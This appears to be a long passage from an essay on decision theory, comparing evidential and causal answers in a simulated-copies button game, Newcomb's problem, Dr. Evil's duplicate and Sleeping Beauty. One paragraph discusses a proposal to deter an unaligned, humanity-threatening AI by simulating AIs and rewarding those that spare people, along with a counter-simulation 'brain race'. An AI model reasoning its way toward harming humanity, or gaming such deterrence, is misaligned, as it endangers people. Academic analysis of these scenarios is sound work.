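*Simulation argument meets decision theory* ends with a variation in which the simulation runs a year later. The original plays in 2014, and the copies play in 2015 but see simulated calendars that still show 2014. A player who presses "sim" should be 99.9 per cent confident that it is really 2015, while a player who presses "not sim" can be certain that it is 2014.

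The delay leaves the expected payoffs unchanged. Elga's principle applies to people at different times, as in O'Leary's case, as well as at the same time, so the probability of being a copy given "sim" is still 1000/1001. The delay only makes the conclusion sound stranger, because people rarely think that pressing a button could settle what the date is.

It does matter if something might stop the simulation in the meantime. Say there is only a 10 per cent chance that the computer will still run it, and the original gets her money either way. Under SSA, with only the players counted, someone who presses "sim" is a copy with probability about 0.1. Her expected payoff is 0.92, so she should prefer "sim". Under SIA, the probability is about 0.99 and the expected payoff about 0.208, so she should prefer "not sim". With imperfect copies, SIA rather than SSA favoured "sim", so neither rule always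 favours the same button.

Bostrom describes a similar case of apparent control over events. Adam and Eve are the only two people, and they know that having a child will lead to billions of descendants. Adam wants an easy hunt, so they firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The chance of such a deer is ordinarily one in ten thousand. But under SSA, if everyone who will ever live counts as an observer, Adam would be very unlikely to find himself among the first two of billions. If having a child would bring the total to two billion people, the odds that a deer will come rise to about 100,000 to 1. In another version, Eve uses the same kind of resolution to "make" the queen of spades the top card of a deck that Adam has already shuffled.

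Bostrom answers that the resolution would be a sign of the deer and not its cause, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. Given SSA and what he knows, Adam would be reasonable to expect the deer, but if he tried the trick, the deer would almost certainly not appear. Under SIA he has no reason to expect it, because the extra weight for a world with billions of people cancels the low probability of being one of the first two.

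The link between which button a player presses and whether the player is a copy is more secure than Adam's link to the deer, because an outside observer would accept it. If the copies match perfectly, the observer would agree with the player that anyone who presses "not sim" is the original and is playing in 2014. In Adam's case, an observer who knew everything he knew about the world, but was not one of its people, would still give the deer one chance in ten thousand of appearing.

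### Learning, causing and acausal influence

Pressing "sim" gives a player evidence that the original pressed it too, and therefore that she is probably a copy. But pressing the button doesn't cause her to be a copy or change the date, whoever she is.

One commenter on the post wrote that a player's choice nevertheless "acausally" affects whether she is simulated. Supporters of this view argue that the player, unlike someone reading a barometer, decides what her evidence will be. Because the same reasoning leads her and the original to the same button, they say, she settles what the original does by settling what that reasoning concludes, even if the original acted a year ago. Opponents reply that she only finds out what the original does.

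Even in this sense, her choice settles at most how many players there are. It can't turn a copy into the original, because if a copy's reasoning had led to "not sim", the original's would have too, and the copy would never have existed.

In the discussion of the post, pallas argued that an action in the game determines the probability of "which agent you have been all along", and that this justifies a broader use of the word "influence". Pallas gave the example of quantum entanglement, in which measurements on distant particles are correlated although nobody can use them to send a signal. But people disagree about whether entanglement involves influence, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the broader use is justified.

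Another commenter compared pressing "sim" to erasing the strongest evidence of global warming from everyone's mind. People would then think a catastrophe less likely, but its actual likelihood would not change. The commenter argued that, similarly, pressing "sim" lowers the player's expected payoff only because it makes her unsure whether she is the original. On this view, she should press it because doing so makes nothing worse for the person who presses it.

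This is right about what the button causes, since an original who presses "sim" remains the original and earns a dollar more. But a player who prefers "not sim" isn't avoiding any evidence. If she presses it and concludes that she is the original, she is correct, so a critic can't accuse her of deceiving herself. The critic has to object that she is choosing an act for the good news it brings rather than for what it causes. The philosopher David Lewis made this complaint against EDT in 1981, saying it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis was right about EDT, but that Newcomb's problem, the case he used, doesn't show it.

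## Why causal and evidential decision theory give opposite answers

A causal and an evidential decision theorist can agree about everything in the button game, including how likely a player is to be a copy given each button, and still press different buttons. They disagree about which probabilities to use to calculate expected payoffs.

### The two calculations

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states the difference in statistical notation. Under EDT, the agent picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the average utility of agents who do a. Under CDT, she picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), where U(a) is the utility she would get if an outside intervention made her do a. To find U(a), we replace the equation that normally produces the act in a causal model with the fixed value a, and leave alone everything that the act doesn't cause. The agent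 calculates both averages from her own beliefs about the world, which may be wrong.

Pressing a button doesn't cause a player to be a copy, so CDT uses the same probability of being a copy, q, for both buttons. "Sim" is then worth 1 − 0.8q and "not sim" is worth 0.9 − 0.8q, so "sim" is better by 0.1 for every q. A causal decision theorist can therefore press "sim" without settling disputes about self-locating credence.

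| Credence in being a copy (q) | "Sim" on CDT | "Not sim" on CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.201 | 0.101 |

An evidential decision theorist lets the probability depend on which button they press. This gives 0.201 for "sim" and 0.9 for "not sim", so they press "not sim".

EDT gives no weight to the payoff of a copy who presses "not sim", since no copy does. CDT gives it a weight of q, which is 0.999 for a player who expects to press "sim". An evidentialist can object that such a player values "not sim" at 0.101 although everyone who presses it gets 0.9. The causal theorist can answer that 0.101 is what the player would get on average if she alone switched to "not sim" while the others still pressed "sim", and that this is the right number to compare, even though it isn't a forecast.

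CDT is a family of theories. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes four groups of causal theorists who disagree about some problems in which neither option dominates. They agree on the button game, because Weatherson counts a theory as causal only if it recommends the dominant option whenever the act does not causally influence the states.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 as a case in which dominance conflicts with expected utility. A chooser sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

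Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works through the sums for a predictor who is right with probability R, whichever choice the person makes. On EDT, the values are

V(one box) = R × $1,000,000

V(both boxes) = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

If R is 0.9, the expected payoff under EDT is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Taking one box is better under EDT whenever R exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Under CDT, the chance that the box is full is the same whatever she takes, so taking both is better by $1,000.

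Newcomb's problem has the same payoffs as the button game if every chooser gets $1 for turning up, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds either $8 or nothing. The chooser can then leave with $10, $9, $2 or $1.

| Newcomb's problem | Button game |
|---|---|
| Taking both boxes | Pressing "sim" |
| Taking only the opaque box | Pressing "not sim" |
| The $1 in the transparent box | The extra $1 for "sim" |
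| The opaque box is full | The player is the original |
| The opaque box is empty | The player is a copy |
| The predictor's accuracy | The match between the original and the copies |

The condition for preferring the dominated option is also the same as in the button game. The opaque box is full with probability R if she takes it alone and 1 − R if she takes both, a difference of 2R − 1. This difference must exceed 1/8, so the predictor must be right more than 56.25 per cent of the time.

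In the discussion of *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, one commenter pointed out that the dominance argument for "sim" would equally support taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Another replied that the two problems are analogous "if and only if anthropic utility is coherent and reasonable", meaning that it must make sense to value outcomes by who one turns out to be.

The main difference between the button game and Newcomb's problem is that the chooser in the button game doesn't know which player she is. She could have a complete list of the players, with each one's position and payoff, and still not know which entry was hers. In Newcomb's problem, she doesn't know what is in a box, which anyone could learn by looking inside.

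The button game also differs from Newcomb's problem in who gains. If Newcomb's predictor is reliable, the same woman leaves with a million dollars if she takes one box and a thousand if she takes both. In the button game, choosing "sim" means the original leaves with $10 and a thousand copies leave with $2 each. Choosing "not sim" means the original leaves with $9 and there are no copies, so nobody is better off. The advantage of "not sim" appears only when a player averages over the people she might be, so someone can take one box in Newcomb's problem and still consistently press "sim".

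Neal thinks that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus because philosophers haven't discussed the problem in concrete terms. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, wrote in 2014 that no real person will ever face it. Neal disagrees, and describes predictors who could work today by sorting people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and predicting that each person will choose what most people in their category choose. Neal argues that it is rational to take both boxes in such cases. Neal also considers a chooser who might herself be the predictor's simulation, which changes what her choice can cause. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers the same possibility.

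Pruss (2025), in *Epistemic utilities and decision theories*, suggests that the conditions under which CDT and EDT tend to disagree are common in ordinary life, because almost every act gives the agent information, but warns that the reasoning may be flawed.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the players' choices are correlated, but each player knows who she is. Heighn's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a version from the literature in which an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way.

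| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The table shows the agent's own payoffs. Let p be her credence that the twin cooperates. On CDT, p is the same whatever she does, so cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more. On EDT, if the twins always match, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000.

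Many people who would take both boxes find it harder to defect here. If the twin is an exact duplicate in an identical room, the agent can't bring about an outcome in which they choose differently. Neal nevertheless holds that CDT is right about the prisoner's dilemma, given the usual assumptions about what the players want.

Players' choices also match in the button game, but no player receives anything because of what another player presses, whereas a twin who cooperates makes the agent a million dollars richer. The original's choice matters to a copy only because the copy wouldn't exist if the original had pressed "not sim". Matched "not sim" choices cost the original a dollar and leave no one else to benefit, so someone who cooperates with a twin because it makes both richer has no similar reason to press "not sim".

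### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidentialists often argue that taking one box must be rational because, as everyone can foresee, people who take one box usually end up rich and people who take both usually don't. Lewis called this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. A player who prefers "not sim" can argue similarly, since those who press it leave with $9 and those who press "sim" leave with $2.01 on average.

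A causal theorist usually replies that the people who took one box were offered more. They had a full box and left $1,000 behind, while those who took both boxes had an empty one and took all the money available to them. Likewise, the original is offered $8 more than a copy whichever button she presses.

Weatherson instead replies that the argument can also be used against EDT. In his example, someone tosses a fair coin and shows the result to Chooser, who then announces "Up" or "Down". A Demon who is excellent at predicting Chooser's strategy hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. Chooser's payoffs are as follows.

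| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

Chooser should say "Up" after heads on any theory, but the theories differ after tails. If the Demon has foreseen that she says "Up" both times, it learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random, so she expects (40 + 28)/2 = 34. If it has foreseen that she says "Down" after tails, it guesses tails and she gets 44. On EDT, she says "Down" because 44 is better than 34. But the Demon can then always infer the coin's result from her announcement, so she gets only 40 after heads and never the 400. Her average is 42. On Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT, she says "Up" both times and averages 127.

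If the 400 payoff were less than 60, the evidentialist would be richer on average. But that payoff is irrelevant after tails, the only point where the two theories disagree. Weatherson concludes that an evidentialist can't coherently use average winnings to choose between the theories. If he is right, comparing $9 with $2.01 restates the evidential calculation and gives no separate reason to trust it.

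### Managing the news

In *An odd decision theory*, Pruss (2025) restates the complaint that following EDT means managing the news. Suppose a gene causes a horrible death one day and makes its carriers very likely to choose ice cream flavour A, while people without it are very likely to choose flavour B. EDT recommends B, however much nicer A tastes, because choosing A would be such bad news. Pruss calls this silly, since choosing a flavour doesn't affect a person's genes.

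One commenter made a similar complaint, comparing pressing "sim" to erasing the evidence of global warming. Another imagined a man who destroys such evidence so that everyone else will think a catastrophe less likely.

An evidentialist can reply that EDT doesn't recommend destroying evidence. Someone who is 70 per cent confident that a climate catastrophe is coming, and is considering shredding the data, judges the act by her current credences, on which the catastrophe is equally likely either way. She cares about the climate, and shredding the data wouldn't improve it even if everyone felt more hopeful afterwards. In the button game, however, on the player's current credences, she is far more likely to be a copy if she presses "sim".

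A player in the button game is unsure who she is from the start, so the comparison doesn't fit. It would fit a game in which the original knew who she was until she pressed "sim" and became unsure only when the copies appeared. The commenter who imagined erasing the evidence also limited the argument to people who think physical continuity makes someone the same person over time. The commenter advised against pressing "sim" if psychological continuity is what matters.

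Pruss's objection applies to any act chosen for what it indicates, including "not sim", even if no evidence is destroyed. An evidentialist can accept this but deny that it is a fault, or argue that an agent who already knew her own beliefs and desires would learn nothing new from the act.

### A decision that undermines itself

Once a player decides on "not sim", she can infer that she is the original. But the original earns more from "sim", so she then seems to have a reason to change her decision.

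Jeffrey proposed requiring that acts be ratifiable, which would rule out decisions of this kind. An act is ratifiable if an agent who has decided on it, and who treats that decision as evidence, expects to do at least as well by going through with it as by switching. A player who has decided on "not sim" is sure that she is the original, so going through with it pays 0.9 and switching would pay 1. A player who has decided on "sim" is almost sure that she is a copy, so going through with it is worth 0.201 and switching would be worth 0.101. Only "sim" is ratifiable, so an evidentialist who accepts Jeffrey's requirement presses the same button as a causal theorist.

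A critic can reply that the player infers too much from her decision. Any copies would have reasoned the same way. Suppose they all settle on "not sim", conclude that they are the original, and then switch to "sim". The original has switched too, so 1,001 players have had this second thought, and 1,000 of them are wrong to think they are the original. Only pressing "not sim" shows that a player is the original, and by then she can't switch.

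An agent who presses "not sim" can still regret it, because she leaves with $9 knowing that "sim" would have paid her $10, and she could have foreseen this. A copy who presses "sim" and leaves with $2 has no such regret, because "not sim" would have paid her only $1. An evidentialist can say that $9 with regret is better than $2 without it, but a causal theorist will answer that no player ever has a choice between $9 and $2.

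CDT has its own stability problems in other games. In the variant where the copies earn more from "not sim", the causal theorist can't settle on a button. This variant resembles Death in Damascus, in which a man tries to avoid Death by choosing between two cities, but choosing either one is evidence that Death is waiting for him there.

### Paying to stay ignorant

Suppose someone offers to tell each player truthfully, before she chooses, whether she is the original or a copy. Under both theories, a player who has been told presses "sim", because it pays her a dollar more either way.

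An evidentialist would rather not hear the answer. If the players all accept the offer to hear it, they all press "sim", so she expects 0.201 beforehand, compared with 0.9 if they all refuse and press "not sim". She would give up as much as 0.699, or $6.99 of her $9, to avoid hearing something true and relevant. A causal theorist would pay nothing, since she presses "sim" whether or not she hears the answer.

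The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Neal observes that if both boxes are transparent, most advocates of either theory think it rational to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the player looks inside. An evidentialist expects $900,000 if she doesn't look and $101,000 if she does, so she would pay up to $799,000 not to look.

This conflicts with the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, regards the general claim as plainly false and examines the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that each state has the same probability whichever act the agent performs. The button game violates this assumption because accepting the offer raises the player's probability of being a copy from 0 to 0.999.

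Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, suggest replacing Good's advice with the rule that an agent should make her act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing so. This gives the evidentialist a good reply. A player who knows who she is presses "sim" whatever the answer, so learning it doesn't help her fit her act to the facts. She also pays only to avoid knowing who she is before she acts, since she can work out that she is the original as soon as she has pressed "not sim".

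The reply explains why the information is useless to her, but a causal theorist will object that she is paying to prevent a decision she would think correct if informed. Ian Wells made a similar argument against EDT in 2019. In his game, as Weatherson describes it, an evidentialist expects to choose badly in the second round, so she pays in the first round to restrict that choice. Ahmed answered that the comparison with a causal theorist is unfair, because each knows which theory she will follow later and so they start with different evidence. Weatherson replies that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the evidentialist expects a full box and the causal theorist expects an empty one. If different evidence makes the comparison unfair, evidentialists also can't support their theory by pointing out that people who take one box end up richer.

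### Whether knowing one's inclination removes the evidence

Some defenders of EDT deny that it recommends dominated acts to people who know their own beliefs and desires. Jeffrey and Ellery Eells developed this "tickle" defence. For example, once a smoker has learned about the gene from her craving, EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does. The same defence applies to Pruss's example if the gene works through a taste for flavour A that the chooser can notice.

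A contestant in Newcomb's problem can sometimes also learn what the opaque box holds before choosing. Neal discusses a case in which the predictor asks the contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Neal therefore doesn't count this as a genuine Newcomb problem. In a genuine one, nothing the contestant knows about herself gives her reason to change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given her choice.

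Philosophers dispute whether introspection can always break the link between acts and states. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, studies models of deliberation as a process and finds that the link does break in some of them, though he calls his proposal modest. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extends this approach to unstable problems and finds that it gives no settled answer on one plausible account of what the agent notices.

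In the button game, a player who notices that she is leaning towards "not sim" can't conclude that she is the original. If the original had the same leaning but pressed "sim" anyway, there would be a thousand copies who had also leaned towards "not sim". So among players with this leaning, one who presses "sim" is still a copy with probability 1000/1001, and one who presses "not sim" is still certainly the original. If the leaning alone showed that she was the original, her choice would give her no further evidence about this, and she should press "sim".

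The same holds for anything else she could notice about herself, because exact copies would share it. The smoker can notice the craving before deciding whether to smoke, but the players share the final outcome of their reasoning, which a player can't observe until she has decided.

The tickle defence does better if the copies can choose differently from the original at the last moment. Suppose all the players lean towards "not sim" but each independently has a 1 per cent chance of pressing "sim". An original who presses "sim" creates a thousand copies, of whom about ten press "sim" and 990 press "not sim". Under SIA, a player who has noticed her leaning is then a copy with probability 10/11 whichever button she presses. Her choice is therefore no longer evidence of whether she is a copy, and "sim" is better by 0.1, at 0.273 against 0.173.

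Under SSA, with only the players counted as observers, an evidentialist who notices her leaning should still press "not sim". A player who presses "sim" is again a copy with probability 10/11, but one who presses "not sim" is a copy with probability of about 0.01. If she presses "not sim", she should put most of her credence in the world where the original followed her leaning and has no copies, because everyone in that world presses "not sim". The expected payoffs are 0.273 for "sim" and 0.892 for "not sim".

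## What changes when the copies exist whatever is chosen

Suppose the computer runs the thousand copies whichever button the original presses. The buttons still determine what each player earns, but they no longer affect how many players there are. A player who can't tell which of the 1,001 she is has the same probability of being a copy, 1000/1001, whether she presses "sim" or "not sim". Her expected payoffs are

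EU(sim) = (1 + 1000 × 0.2)/1001 ≈ 0.201

EU(not sim) = (0.9 + 1000 × 0.1)/1001 ≈ 0.101

Causal and evidential decision theorists both calculate these figures, and both press "sim". The expected payoff of "sim" is the same as in the original game, but the expected payoff of "not sim" falls from 0.9 to 0.101, because a player who presses it can no longer infer that she is the original.

The altered game keeps the payoffs, the thousand copies and the player's uncertainty about who she is, but the two theories no longer conflict. The original puzzle therefore depends on the copies existing only if the original player presses "sim".

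The copies' payoff for "not sim" also matters now, because a thousand copies collect it if everyone presses "not sim", whereas none do in the original game. If it were $3 instead of $1, both theories would favour "not sim", at about $3.01 against $2.01 for "sim".

### How much must depend on the choice

In games between these two, m copies exist whatever the player presses, and pressing "sim" adds a thousand more. A player who presses "not sim" is then a copy with probability m/(m + 1).

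| Guaranteed copies | Expected payoff of "sim" | Expected payoff of "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.201 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.201 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.300 |
| 6 | 0.201 | 0.214 |
| 7 | 0.201 | 0.200 |

With seven guaranteed copies, an evidential decision theorist switches to "sim", although pressing it still creates a thousand people. A player who presses "not sim" is already 87.5 per cent likely to be a copy, so creating more copies can't raise that probability by the 1/8 that the reversal requires.

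Chance can weaken the dependence as well. Suppose that when the original presses "not sim", there is a 10 per cent chance that the computer malfunctions and runs the thousand copies anyway, and that these copies also press "not sim". Under SSA, with only the players counted as observers, "not sim" is still worth 0.82. Under SIA it is worth about 0.108, so "sim" is better. "Sim" becomes the better choice when the malfunction rate passes about 87.5 per cent under SSA, but only 0.7 per cent under SIA. The SIA threshold is the same as for copies who slip, because at both thresholds about seven copies on average press "not sim" for every original who does.

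### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In the fixed-copies game, a player's uncertainty about who she is doesn't affect what she should do. It can matter in other games with a fixed number of copies, as in the title story of Elga's paper.

Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, whose messages he knows are never false or misleading, tells him that it has just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and he is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if Dup surrenders within ten minutes and torture him otherwise.

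Before the message arrived, Dr. Evil might have planned to ignore any such threat, reasoning that he would know he was Dr. Evil and that he didn't care if a deluded duplicate suffered. Elga thinks this plan fails once Dr. Evil has read the message. He should then be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil, and he should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

Elga puts no numbers on the outcomes, but these will serve:

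| | If he is Dr. Evil | If he is Dup |
|---|---|---|
| He surrenders | 0 | 0 |
| He refuses | 1 | −10 |

Let q be his credence that he is Dup. Surrendering is worth 0, and refusing is worth (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q, which is −4.5 when q is 1/2.

This calculation doesn't require acausal influence. The Force has already made the duplicate, so q is the same whatever the reader of the message does. Surrendering causes his captors to treat him well if he is Dup, and refusing causes his plan to succeed if he is Dr. Evil. His choice may also be evidence of what the other man will do, but he doesn't care what happens to the other man. A causal decision theorist and an evidential one therefore make the same calculation, and both surrender.

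Neither act dominates, because which one is better depends on who he is, so his uncertainty about that can settle the choice. But in the button game, "sim" pays more whether the player is the original or a copy, so merely becoming less sure that she is the original gives her no new reason to avoid it.

With these payoffs, Dr. Evil should surrender if q is above 1/11. So Weatherson, who denies that Dr. Evil needs an exact credence, could agree with Elga's verdict if q ranged from, say, 0.2 to 0.8. If q ranged from 0 to 1, expected payoffs wouldn't determine whether Dr. Evil should surrender, and he couldn't use dominance to decide, as a player in the button game could.

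Dr. Evil's problem would resemble the button game if the Force threatened to make Dup later, and only if Dr. Evil refused. Dup would live through the same ten minutes, and the Force would torture him whatever he did. Refusing would therefore gain Dr. Evil 1 and leave Dup no worse off, so a causal decision theorist would refuse. An evidential decision theorist would surrender, because if he surrenders he is certainly Dr. Evil and gets 0, whereas if he refuses he is equally likely to be Dr. Evil or Dup, and his expected payoff is −4.5.

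Elga isn't entirely comfortable with the original verdict, because Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation in advance with hundreds of brains in vats, each having his experiences and due to be tortured if it surrendered. With 300 of them, a reader of the message would almost certainly be one of the brains, and refusing would be safer. Dr. Evil's memory of installing them wouldn't show that he wasn't one, since the brains would have the same memory. The Force could respond with thousands of brains due to be tortured if they refused, and Dr. Evil could answer with millions. Elga dislikes the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race".

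Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggests that if humanity keeps control of its future, it should simulate AIs that could wipe humanity out and reward those that spare it. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would then have a reason to spare people. This resembles the Dr. Evil case rather than the button game, because the AI's choice doesn't determine whether humans run the simulations, and a simulated AI's action would cause its reward. Lucius Bushnaq objected in the discussion that a victorious AI could run far more simulations of its own, which would be another brain race.

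### The chooser in Newcomb's problem as a simulation

A similar uncertainty might lead a causal decision theorist to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The predictor might work out what the chooser will do by simulating her. If the simulation is good enough, someone looking at the two boxes can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulated one.

Cooper and colleagues set out the sum for a chooser who gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If she is the real chooser, taking one box costs her the $1,000 in the transparent one. The advantage of taking one box is

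0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Even a small credence would do. One box is better on CDT whenever the chooser's credence in being the simulation exceeds 1/1001.

Neal favours taking both boxes when the predictor merely sorts people into categories, but accepts this reasoning for predictors that are almost never wrong. Neal argues that such accuracy would require simulating a person's thoughts, which may be beyond any possible technology. The simulated chooser would also be conscious under functionalism, which identifies mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. CDT and EDT would then both recommend taking one box. If the predictor ran several somewhat unreliable simulations, a chooser might do best to choose at random.

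Simulating the chooser may seem to change Newcomb's problem, because the original chooser acts after the predictor has filled the boxes and a simulated one acts before. The causal argument for taking one box depends on this difference. It shows that the chooser may be a simulation, acting before the predictor has decided whether to fill the box, but not that anyone can affect a box that is already full or empty.

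The argument also requires the simulated chooser to care about the real one's money. Suppose she doesn't, and the predictor switches her off as soon as she has chosen. Taking one box then gains her nothing if she is the simulation and still loses her $1,000 if she is real, so on CDT she should take both boxes whatever her credence that she is the simulation. Dup doesn't need to care about anyone else, because surrendering spares him torture himself.

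### CDT with generalised thirding

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the simulation reading extends. They use policy evaluation as their standard, judging a rule for choosing by its results wherever it is followed, from the standpoint of an agent who doesn't yet know which individual she is. In Newcomb's problem, the best policy is to take one box. They look for self-locating credences that would make CDT agree with the best policy in any problem where other choices depend on the agent's.

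Their example of a less accurate predictor shows why the choice of credences matters. The predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box only if she takes one box in the simulation, so its predictions are right 75 per cent of the time overall.

On heads there is one chooser, and on tails there are two. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. Researchers wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they make her forget the earlier waking. "Halfers" say that on waking she should give heads a credence of 1/2, and "thirders" say 1/3. In the predictor's game, a halfer gives a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder gives 1/3.

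With $1,000 in the transparent box, both take one box on CDT. Raise the amount to $400,000 and they part. As a policy, taking one box brings in $750,000 on average and taking both brings in $650,000. For the thirder, the causal advantage of one box is

(1/3) × $1,000,000 − (2/3) × $400,000 ≈ $66,667

For the halfer it is

(1/4) × $1,000,000 − (3/4) × $400,000 = −$50,000

So the halfer takes both boxes and does worse on average. The thirder's figure of $66,667 is the $100,000 difference between the two policies divided by 1.5, the average number of choosers.

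*Generalised thirding* extends the thirder's rule to any number of decision points, and is another name for SIA. The agent's credence in being at a given point is

(expected number of times that point occurs) / (expected number of times that any decision point occurs)

where both expectations assume that she follows a certain policy. On the version of CDT that Cooper and colleagues use, a policy is acceptable if it is ratifiable. An agent who has these credences, and who expects the policy to be followed at every other point, can't do better by departing from it at her own.

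Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that when all the choosers are exact copies, the best policy is always acceptable to CDT with generalised thirding. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2022 that a policy is acceptable exactly when no small shift of probability towards an action would, to a first approximation, raise the policy's expected utility.

*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing against such results. It reports a comment by the philosopher Briggs that a halfer can be led into bets that guarantee a loss only if she also follows CDT, so it rejects CDT for this problem and keeps halfing. The proofs therefore support a combination of credences and a decision theory, and someone who prefers EDT can reject both.

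### Beyond exact copies

The new results in Cooper and colleagues' paper are about predictors, twins and others who are not exact copies. A *dependence function* specifies how likely such a person is to take each action, given how likely the agent is to take each of hers.

In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

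F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

The figures would be the same if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations of her and one real Dorothea, so her credence that she is a simulation is 6/7.

Three policies are then acceptable on CDT. Dorothea can always defect, for an expected utility of about 2.08; cooperate about 36 per cent of the time, for about 1.68; or cooperate about 88 per cent of the time, for about 2.19. The 88 per cent policy is the best possible, but the 36 per cent policy is the worst. The theorems guarantee that CDT accepts the best policy, but not that an agent who follows CDT will end up with it.

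A finite number of simulations cannot reproduce every dependence function exactly. If the function is continuous, so that a slight change in the agent's policy never makes another person's behaviour jump, a series of simulation models can approximate it as closely as one likes. Some acceptable policies in those models then approach the best policy in the real problem. If the function also has a well-defined slope everywhere, the agent can do without simulations and instead weight her credence in being each other person according to how sharply that person's behaviour responds to a small change in hers. Cooper and colleagues call this "generalised generalised thirding" and prove that the best policy is again acceptable.

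The approach provably fails in some problems where a dependence function jumps, because no reasonable self-locating credences make the best policy acceptable to CDT. Credences are reasonable here if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy who might exist, gives none to situations that cannot arise, and treats her act as making a copy's matching act more likely if she is that copy. The results also assume that people who randomise do so independently each time they choose, and they don't hold without this assumption.

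### Applying the result to the button game

Cooper and colleagues don't discuss the button game. The calculations that follow are not theirs, but apply their definitions to it.

The theorems don't cover the game if each player values only its own payoff. They are about an agent with one utility function, which assigns a single number to each way the game can end. When everyone presses "sim", the original gets $10 and each copy gets $2, so no single number represents the value of that outcome to every player.

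On CDT, "sim" is better than "not sim" by 0.1 whatever the player's self-locating credence. The simulation reading works for Newcomb's problem because the chooser might be the simulation, which does good by taking one box. In the button game, pressing "not sim" does the player no good whether or not she is a simulation.

Now suppose that the players share a goal, and that the goal is the average payoff of everyone who exists. Whether a selfish person should have such a goal is a separate question. Each way the game can end now has a single value. Let every player press "sim" with probability p, each randomising independently. If the original presses "not sim", the average is 0.9. If she presses "sim", she gets 1 and each copy expects 0.1 + 0.1p, so the average is (101 + 100p)/1001. The expected value of the policy is

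V(p) = 0.9(1 − p) + p(101 + 100p)/1001

Its slope is −0.9 + (101 + 200p)/1001, which rises from about −0.80 at p = 0 to about −0.60 at p = 1. Because the slope is always negative, shifting probability towards "not sim" improves the policy. By Oesterheld and Conitzer's condition, the only policy CDT with generalised thirding allows is to always press "not sim".

The same answer follows directly from the definitions. There is one original and, on average, 1000p copies, so a player's credence in being the original is 1/(1 + 1000p). The case least favourable to "not sim" is the one where she expects everyone to press "sim", so p = 1 and her credence in being the original is only 1/1001.

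| | Credence | Effect on the average of pressing "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| She is the original | 1/1001 | +0.699 |
| She is a copy | 1000/1001 | −0.0001 |

Weighted by these credences, the gain is about 0.0007 and the loss about 0.0001. The player is almost certainly a copy, but a copy's choice barely changes the average, while the original's choice determines whether the average includes a thousand low payoffs. So she presses "not sim" for the effects her act might have. A halfer with the same goal would also press it, since she is always at least as confident as the thirder that she is the original.

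Other shared goals again favor "sim". If the players wanted the largest total and the others pressed "sim", the original would add about 200 to the total by pressing it too, and a copy would add 0.1. If they all cared only about the original's money, as the simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem cares only about the real chooser's money, the original would gain 0.1 by pressing "sim" and a copy's choice would make no difference.

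## Whose payoff counts when one choice settles what every copy does

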